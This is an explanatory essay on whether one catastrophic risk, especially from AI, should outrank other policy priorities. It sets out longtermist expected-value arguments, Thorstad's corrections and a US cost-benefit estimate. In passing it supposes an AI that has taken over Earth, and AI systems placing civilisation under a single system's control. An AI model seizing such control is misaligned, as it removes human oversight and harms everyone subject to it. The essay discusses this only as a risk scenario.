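# Should one catastrophic risk dominate all other policy priorities?

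## What it would mean for one risk to come first

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since the early 2000s philosophers and economists, and more recently AI researchers, have argued over how much of the world's money and attention such risks deserve. Some of them hold that one risk, usually the risk from AI, is so likely or so grave that it should come before every other policy concern. Others think it is one of several serious problems.

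Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a risk to come first. A modest claim is that governments neglect the risk, which could be true of dozens of problems at once. A stronger claim is that a donor's next dollar should go to that risk. The strongest is that no gain in health, income or liberty could justify leaving any of the risk in place, and it needs much more argument than the other two.

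### Catastrophes, expected value and marginal value

Researchers define a global catastrophe very differently. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* sets the threshold at 5 billion deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, sets it at the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive, or about 800 million people today. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025, uses a far lower threshold for a "catastrophic" outcome, such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The COVID-19 pandemic easily meets this last threshold but falls far short of the other two. Readers can therefore infer little about the probability of one of these events from an estimate for another.

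An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow, because people who study these risks worry just as much about a war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Extinction also has to be premature to count, since humanity will die out eventually in any case. In the U.S. Code, "existential risk" means only the potential for human extinction.

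Global and existential catastrophes overlap, but they are not the same. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt, even thousands of years later. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed comparatively few people.

Analysts use expected value to compare a disaster that may never happen with an everyday problem. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing next year, and a failure would kill 2,000 people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20 lives. A road junction that kills five people every year has an expected loss of five lives. By this measure the dam is the bigger problem, although there is a 99% chance that it will kill nobody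 next year.

Deciding where to spend requires knowing the marginal value of spending, which is the good that the next unit of money, work or attention does, and not just the size of the problem. A city might save 500 lives a year with $10 million of vaccinations, with most of those lives saved by the first few million, which protect the people in greatest danger. If an eleventh million would save only 2 more, its marginal value is 2 lives, and a council with a million to spare should base its decision on that figure rather than on the 500.

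### Five meanings of "dominates"

Someone who says that a risk dominates all other priorities may mean any of the following.

- (a) Largest expected loss: the risk costs more in expectation than any other problem.
- (b) Best next use: the next dollar or hour does more good here than anywhere else.
- (c) Largest share: this risk should get more of the budget than any other problem.
- (d) Strict priority: no gain elsewhere, however large, can outweigh any cut in this risk, however small.
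- (e) Side constraint: other policies may pursue their own aims so long as they do not raise this risk, or do not push it past some limit.

An invented budget shows how far these come apart. A country faces three problems over the next ten years. A rare disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, which makes an expected loss of 100,000 lives. An infectious disease will kill 40,000 people, and road accidents will kill 10,000. The government has $700 million and hands it out in blocks of $100 million. Its analysts estimate how many lives each further block would save in expectation:

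| Problem | 1st block | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 3,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Disease | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 900 | 700 | 500 |
| Roads | 1,100 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

The first block for the disaster cuts its probability from 1% to 0.97%. After the second block the good projects run out.

The disaster has the largest expected loss, twice that of the other two problems together, so (a) holds. The government would save the most lives by picking the seven largest numbers in the table, which puts $400 million into the disease, $200 million into the disaster and $100 million into the roads, and saves 11,600 lives in expectation. The disease gets the largest share, so (c) fails. An eighth block would save 900 lives from the disease and only 200 from the disaster, so (b) fails too. It did hold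 before any money was spent, when the disaster offered the best first block of the three. A government that gave the disaster strict priority, as in (d), would spend all $700 million on it and save 4,400 lives. It would save 7,200 fewer lives in exchange for lowering a 1% risk by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

A defender of strict priority will say that the analysts have counted the wrong thing. Suppose the disaster would also cut off all later generations, and that this made it a thousand times worse. Every number in the top row then grows a thousandfold, the seventh block for the disaster is worth 20,000 lives on the same scale, and the whole budget goes to the disaster. Most arguments for putting one risk first work this way. They still weigh one thing against another, so a large enough gain on the roads could in principle win, which strict priority rules out whatever the numbers.

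In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb and colleagues treat ruin, meaning destruction from which there is no recovery, as an infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero of an infinite harm gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite gain can balance. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis, the comparison of a policy's costs and benefits in money, does not apply to such risks. But this reasoning makes a one-in-ten chance of ruin and a one-in-a-billion chance equally bad, so the calculation cannot show which of the two to tackle first.

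A side constraint works differently from all of these. It forbids the government from raising the risk of the disaster, even when doing so would save more lives in expectation, but does not require it to spend money reducing the existing risk. If a new laboratory would save 900 more people from the disease but raise the chance of the disaster by 0.005 percentage points, which is 500 expected deaths, weighing the lives saved against the expected deaths would favour the laboratory, but the constraint would forbid it.

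### A career, a foundation and a government

Which of the five meanings matters depends on who is choosing. For someone choosing a job, (b) and their own abilities are almost all that matters, because one person's career is too short to use up the opportunities in a field, and splitting it between two professions may well achieve less than spending it all in one. *Discussion Thread* introduced an online debate on this kind of choice in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. It defined "on the margin" as where the next talented person or funder with no prior preference would do the most good, and asked whether that was in preventing extinction or in improving the futures where humanity survives. Even within the movement, answers varied widely. Some participants doubted that anyone could steer the long-run future at all, others put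 reducing suffering first, and one said they had no idea.

A foundation can be large enough to exhaust the best projects in a field, as the government does with the disaster in the table. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that funds work on global health, farm animals and catastrophic risks, gave this as a reason against choosing a single cause, which would bring "rapidly diminishing returns". Its other reason is that it finds several sets of moral and factual assumptions plausible and none clearly better than the rest. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a fund for donors who want their marginal dollar to do the most good in any field, which is sense (b). The fund still divides its money between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

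Governments spend other people's money, and many of those people disagree about how much the far future is worth. Shulman and Thornley consider this a decisive objection to what they call a strong longtermist policy, one that starts from the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority.) Such a policy, they say, could involve paying researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks, and building self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Paying for it would require higher taxes and cuts to Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley expect that a democratic government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens.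 They also argue, on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, that the American government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than it does. The two positions are consistent, because a government can increase this spending without putting it above every other priority.

A government also has to consider many dangers at once. The U.S. Code requires a report to Congress every ten years that covers severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences where these are feasible. But governments, unlike donors and job-seekers, can forbid things. A ban may use very little of the budget and still impose large burdens on everyone it binds, so a risk's share of public spending is a poor guide to how much priority a state gives it.

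None of these choices determines the others. For example, a person may reasonably spend a whole career on a risk that should get 1% of the state's budget.

### Where public positions fall

The best-known public statement on AI and extinction makes none of the five claims. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". This wording makes it one priority among several. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, asked for as much effort as the world had put into nuclear risks. The release also called for action on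 the harms that AI was already causing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They think the only acceptable solution is to prevent the creation of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until the catastrophic risks are under control. This has the form of a side constraint. Companies could keep using today's AI, but nobody could train systems above a set limit. The paper's defence of this constraint still involves weighing harms against each other. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors money and open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

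The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closest to strict priority in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". He argued that for one kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes the line in order to dispute it, and identifies this utilitarian as someone who wants the largest possible total of well-being and is neutral about risk. Bostrom's claim therefore depends on a moral theory. It also covers existential risks as a class and does not single out AI.

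### What strict priority has to assume

Getting from "this risk is very serious" to "this risk outranks everything else" takes a chain of premises. An argument that runs through expected value needs roughly these:

1. The loss would be of a different order from other losses. That usually means counting the people who would never be born. Greaves notes that this is controversial: on some moral views premature extinction is not enormously bad, and on a few it is not bad at all. Someone who counts only people now alive has to show that their deaths are enough.
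2. Enormous stakes keep their full weight even when the probability of affecting them is tiny.
3. The probabilities are good enough to act on, including the probability that a given policy lowers the risk and does not raise it.
4. More effort goes on reducing the risk, at a rate that still beats every other use of the money.
5. Nothing else has effects as large and as lasting. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 without it, refusing the government gives 0.99 × 100 = 99 and accepting it gives 95. A rule of minimising existential risk picks the 95.
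6. The moral view behind the ranking is correct, or so probably correct that rival views get no say.
7. The risk has no equals. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics might also end humanity's prospects, and a measure against one danger can feed another. If a halt to AI did lead to a permanent dictatorship, that would be an existential catastrophe too.
8. Where a government does the choosing, it may impose the costs on citizens who reject premises 1 to 7.

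## The argument from the number of future lives

People who rank one risk above all other priorities usually do so because of the number of people who might live in the future. About 8 billion people are alive today, and millions of times as many could follow if humanity lasts as long as Earth stays habitable. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so even a very small reduction in its probability might do more good than saving many lives now.

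The best-known version of this argument began with *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives for every second of delay. If the stars instead powered computers that ran simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

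Bostrom argued that utilitarians should care far more about the safety of technological progress than about its speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so raising the chance of ever settling space by one percentage point is worth more than preventing a delay of 10 million years.

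Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) makes the same case without assuming space travel. If Earth had a population of a billion for another billion years, and each person lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation.

### The premises

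Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, turn this into an argument about how a society should spend its money. They defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions, and they count everything more than about 100 years away as the far future. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The expected number of future people is vast.
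2. Those people's lives would be good on average, and a good life in the distant future counts for as much as a life saved today.
3. Society can pay for things that make extinction less likely.
4. The effect lasts. Extinction is permanent, and a humanity that avoids it soon can expect to survive for a very long time.
5. An option is worth its expected value, even when its chance of making a difference is tiny.
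6. The best spending of this kind does many times more expected good than anything the same money could do in the near future.
7. So the best uses of society's money are the ones that are best for the far future.

Some moral views reject the second premise because they give less weight to people who do not exist yet. The fourth premise addresses the doubt that the effects of most actions fade with time and become impossible to predict.

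Greaves and MacAskill claim that reducing extinction risk is the best use of the next dollar, which is a weaker claim than that it should have strict priority. They say they are not sure their conclusion would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

### Multiplying it through

For the size of the future, Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios by Toby Newberry, who estimated how many lives each region could support and for how long:

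| Where civilisation lives | Biological humans only | With digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The smallest figure, 10¹⁴, comes from multiplying 10 billion lives a century by 10,000 centuries, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gets the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity keeps that population for a billion years.

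The scenarios with the most future lives largely determine the expected number, even when they are unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to it. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. They also use lower estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, so that the argument does not depend entirely on speculative scenarios.

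They compare this with insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $1 billion saves 250,000 lives. Suppose the same $1 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. If there are 10¹⁴ lives to come, that would save 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 100 million lives in expectation, or 400 times as many as the nets. If there are 10²⁴ lives to come, it would save 10¹⁸ in expectation.

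Whether a billion dollars can buy such a cut is a separate question. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected lives saved per $100 for three kinds of work:

| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems, against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
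| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate of the future, only the AI work is more cost-effective than the nets, and its cost-effectiveness figure has the weakest support. That figure combines a chance of at least 0.1% that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century with a guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the value of AI safety work. They add that if no known project were good enough, society could still pay for research to find one, or save the money until one appears.

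### What happens if every century is dangerous

The figure of 100 million lives assumes that if humanity gets through the present danger, it will then survive for 10,000 centuries. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) examines what happens if the later centuries are dangerous too, extending a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In their model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same probability, r, of going extinct in each century.

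Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

because each term is 1 − r times the one before, and the sum of such a series is its first term divided by r. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

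Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the later risks alone. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it brings this century's value and everything after it, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

and r drops out. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v. Halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both are worth half a century.

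This result is surprising because people usually cite high estimates of the risk as a reason to spend more on reducing it. In this model, a high risk makes a catastrophe this century more likely, but it also means humanity would probably not last long after escaping one, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the cut is instead a fixed number of percentage points, a high estimate weakens the case for reducing the risk. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20%, and 0.5v when it is 0.2%.

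In the comparison with malaria nets, the nets now save more lives. With 10 billion lives a century and a constant 20% risk per century, getting through this century brings an expected five centuries' worth of lives, or 50 billion. One millionth of that is 50,000 lives, fewer than the 250,000 the nets save.

Some work against extinction could still be a good use of money. A century of 10 billion lives is worth a great deal, and if $1 billion could remove 1% of this century's total extinction risk, the gain would be 100 million lives. But without the enormous numbers of future people, the argument depends on how much risk the money removes.

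Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might make reducing risk more valuable. If value grows steadily, so that the hundredth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is 20% per century and 50v if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth makes survival more valuable, but it strengthens the optimists' case for reducing risk far more than the pessimists'. Without growth, even an action that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of v if the risk started at 20%.

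### The time of perils

High risk today is compatible with an enormous future if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

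Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth if the risk is 20% per century during the perils:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The perilous period has to be short, since humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving 20 centuries of it, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, the one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth about 80 million lives, close to the original estimate of 100 million.

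So pessimists about the present need to be optimists about the later future, and they have no obvious reason to be. They mostly blame new technology for the danger, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan, and later Ord, hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk so much. A fall from 20% to 0.01%, for instance, is a 2,000-fold reduction. If humanity became wiser by acting as one nation, that world state would have less than seven times as many people to protect as India or China, since each already has more than 15% of the world's population. By this measure, it would also have less than seven times as much reason as either country to prevent extinction.

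Space settlement would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. He attributes most of the rest to engineered pandemics and AI, and a Martian colony would offer little protection from an AI that had already taken over Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they would take millennia to build.

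Thorstad leaves aside the important argument that advanced AI could itself end the perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. Many people with high estimates of existential risk think AI accounts for the largest part of it. In their view, the outcome of AI development may determine both whether humanity survives this century and how safe it is afterwards.

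### Whether growth makes the world safer

Thorstad thinks the best argument for the hypothesis is probably an economic one. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, first issued in 2020, models a society that divides its workers and researchers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. The risk rises with consumption, C, and falls with the amount of safety, H. It is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where ε and β set the strength of each effect.

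As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, while they would lose more in a catastrophe because their lives are better. They therefore move labour and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises at first, then falls towards zero. Some economists have proposed a similar path for pollution, the environmental Kuznets curve, in which countries pollute more as they industrialise and less once they are rich. But Aschenbrenner finds that a catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

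Later versions of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) give another reason why growth might help, which is that faster progress means less time at each level of technology. Suppose the weapons of some period carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until better defences arrive. If the defences take ten years, the total risk is nearly 10%, and if they take five it is about 5%. Economists call this state risk, because it comes from remaining in a dangerous state.

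Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, such as the first test of a dangerous machine. Stopping progress for good would avoid the test, but speeding it up only brings the test forward, which leaves the total risk unchanged unless hurried tests are more dangerous. In that case, growth can be too fast. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) still concludes, as quoted in 2PM's commentary *Strategy* (2026), that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. It adds that this rate "may easily be high". Bostrom's choice between speed and safety is therefore less stark than it looked in 2003, since some increases in speed also make humanity safer.

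Thorstad objects that the 2020 model wrongly treats consumption as the cause of risk. Consumption does drive climate change, but risks from AI and engineered pathogens grow with technology, which the safety sector uses too. Safety research can also be dangerous. A method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to send one towards it, which is why Ord thinks developing such a method would be a bad idea. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to let others pay. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can similarly lead a country to build dangerous technology, however rich it is.

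The later version partly allows for this, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner make an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures. A race between states to build dangerous AI could well be such a failure. The growth argument describes a way the risk could fall but gives little reason to be confident that the risk will fall.

### Three corrections to published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to well-known calculations.

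The mistake he finds in Bostrom's 2013 figure concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the 10 million centuries in Bostrom's scenario, humanity would need an average risk of less than about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century. It would also require the cooperation of future generations, whom nobody alive today can bind.

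Bostrom's calculation can still hold despite this if there is some chance that later centuries turn out safe for other reasons. Money spent today would then only have to get humanity through the present danger.

The mistake about background risk is to treat one danger as the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of an extinction-level biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, a population of 10 billion would last another million years. Using one of their three estimates of the biological risk, they put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century from all causes, and counts only the cut in this century's biological risk. The cost then rises 2,000-fold, to between $35,000 and $100,000, because the expected future shrinks from 10,000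 centuries to five.

If the total risk is 1% per century, the correction is a factor of 100 and the cost is $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life. Many governments would accept that, since they value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. But it is far more than the roughly $100 per year of life that Thorstad assumes for the best global health charities. A programme can therefore deserve more public money than it gets even if donors would do more good by giving elsewhere.

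If biological risk is b and total risk is r, then by the same formula, cutting b by a fraction f is worth f × v × b/r. With the other dangers fixed, a larger b makes the work more valuable, so someone who thinks AI accounts for most of the total risk has a reason to work on AI before pandemics. But the value cannot exceed f × v if later centuries remain as dangerous as this one.

Thorstad's remaining correction concerns population. The large estimates assume humanity will fill whatever space it has, but most demographers expect world population to peak by about 2100 and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill pictured 5 × 10¹⁶ future people, about two million times as many. With 30 billion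 lives to come, the one-in-a-million cut in risk saves only 30,000.

Assumptions about population growth affect the argument even in futures with space travel. Christian Tarsney compared spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on global health, in a model where settlers spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction was the better use of the money if the later risk was below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad assumed that settlers spend a thousand years building up each new planet before moving on, the threshold dropped to about 0.15%.

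These projections are uncertain. Groups with high fertility could become a larger share of the population, although Thorstad notes that their fertility is also falling quickly and that children do not reliably copy their parents' family size. Digital minds would be a bigger exception, because their makers could program them to value expansion.

### The reply from a small chance of a long future

The main reply is that nobody should be certain the future will be dangerous or small. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and only a 10% chance that humanity, after escaping one catastrophe, would avoid all others until it reached that point. Together these make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable. If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, the value falls to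 that of 10²² lives, and the one-in-a-million cut in risk still saves an expected 10¹⁶. The essay answers the population argument in the same way. A 1% chance that humanity tries to create as many people as possible reduces the expected number of lives by only another factor of 100.

The reply works because the expected length of the future is an average of possible lengths, and a few very long ones dominate it. Suppose someone sees a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it will be 0.01% from now on. The expected future is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10,000, or about 1,000 centuries. Averaging the two risks first gives a risk of about 18% and a future of between five and six centuries, which badly understates what is at stake.

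A small chance of a safe future can offset the advantage of malaria nets, which save 250,000 lives, compared with about 50,000 expected lives from the dangerous future. If the safe future lasts a million years at 10 billion lives a century, a 0.2% chance of it makes up the difference. Thorstad's arguments give good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall, but they do not show that the chance of a safe future is below 0.2%. If the safe future contains 10²⁴ lives, a chance of one in 5 trillion would be enough.

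A 0.2% chance of a long future is small, but people often act on chances of that size. To rely on a chance of one in 5 trillion, by contrast, a person has to believe that the probability of a huge future does not shrink as fast as its size grows, and has to give that future its full weight however improbable it is. The essay defends the first assumption by arguing that nobody can be sure that probability always falls in proportion to size. One reader objected that in ordinary life large promised rewards often come with a lower expected payoff, and saw no reason for that pattern to stop at astronomical ones.

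Giving the huge future its full weight leads to what decision theorists call fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large good. The essay assumes this outright when it discusses infinite value. Even without infinities, the argument also requires giving full weight to the one-in-a-million chance that the money prevents extinction, however likely the long future is.

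Another reader pointed out that the reply makes the argument depend on a technology that could remove almost all other risks, probably very advanced AI, and that people who do not expect superintelligence have little reason to accept this. The essay also makes the stronger claim that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value of the future infinite. A third reader replied that the same chance remains whichever option one chooses. Every option then has infinite expected value, so the calculation can no longer rank preventing extinction above buying malaria nets.

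## The argument from the lives of people now alive

A catastrophe that ended humanity would also kill about 8 billion living people, and preventing those deaths might alone justify a great deal of spending. This argument doesn't depend on how long humanity will last or how much people who may never exist matter. Richard Posner, an American judge, made an early version of it in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He used the monetary values that economists place on saving lives to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid such disasters. Two more recent calculations estimate how much the United States should pay.

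### What governments pay to save a life

US agencies that write safety rules use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, added up until the cuts are expected to prevent one death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. That is the 2025 figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for changes in prices and incomes. The 2012 figure was $9.1 million.

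Economists get these numbers from choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. American agencies mostly look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, while European ones tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. Neither method measures what anyone would pay to avoid a large risk of death, or the death of everyone at once.

Agencies also discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At 7% a year, $100 of benefit in ten years is worth about $51 today. US guidance from 2003 told agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision, described in the journal article *Circular A-4*, lowered the central rate to 2%. The White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

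Officials do not always accept such calculations, even for familiar dangers. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, citing the uncertainty of the estimates (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). Its administrator said the agency would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Estimates for an AI catastrophe are far more uncertain than those for air pollution.

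### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method to a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They use mostly Ord's estimates and put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people in the next decade at about 1.85%. That gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

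They estimate the cost of the measures over ten years as follows:

| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other defences in President Biden's 2023 budget plan, extended to a decade | $176.4 billion |
| A network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | $10 billion |
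| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |

This comes to $319.6 billion, which they round up to "less than $400 billion". They assume the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

The benefit follows in four steps.

1. World population will stay below 9 billion over the decade, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of everyone. If Americans face the same danger as others, the package lowers each American's risk of death by 5/9 × 0.1, or about 0.055 percentage points.
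2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. This calculation excludes the lives of foreigners and the smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent.

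Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make the package look bad. They consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more likely, which takes the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. With the department's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio passes 20:

| Cut in risk (percentage points) | Value per life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit ÷ $400 billion |
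|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
| 0.01 | $11.8 million | 3% | $161 billion | 0.4 |

The last row, which is not one of theirs, shows how much the result depends on the cut in risk. If the package achieves only a tenth of the smaller cut, it fails the test even with a high value of life and a low discount rate. With their cautious inputs, it breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

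Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point reduction with a thought experiment about 1,000 versions of the world that differ in whatever people are now unsure about. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of them. With a total risk of 1.85%, catastrophe would strike in only about 18 or 19 of those worlds, so the package has to prevent about one in every 18 catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

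The pandemic measures have firmer support, because they would pay for themselves by preventing the kind of disaster that has happened before. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. A pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century, which is a risk of 1% a year. Cutting that risk to 0.8% has an expected benefit of 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. The case for most of the package therefore does not depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters.

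The AI measures depend on such forecasts, but they cost little. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. AI is more than half of the combined risk, yet it gets about 3% of the money. This split follows from adding up the costs of particular projects, though Shulman and Thornley do not explain it this way. A detection network needs equipment and staff nationwide, whereas a research field may be small enough that $10 billion is a lot of money. With their cautious inputs, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0016 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000.

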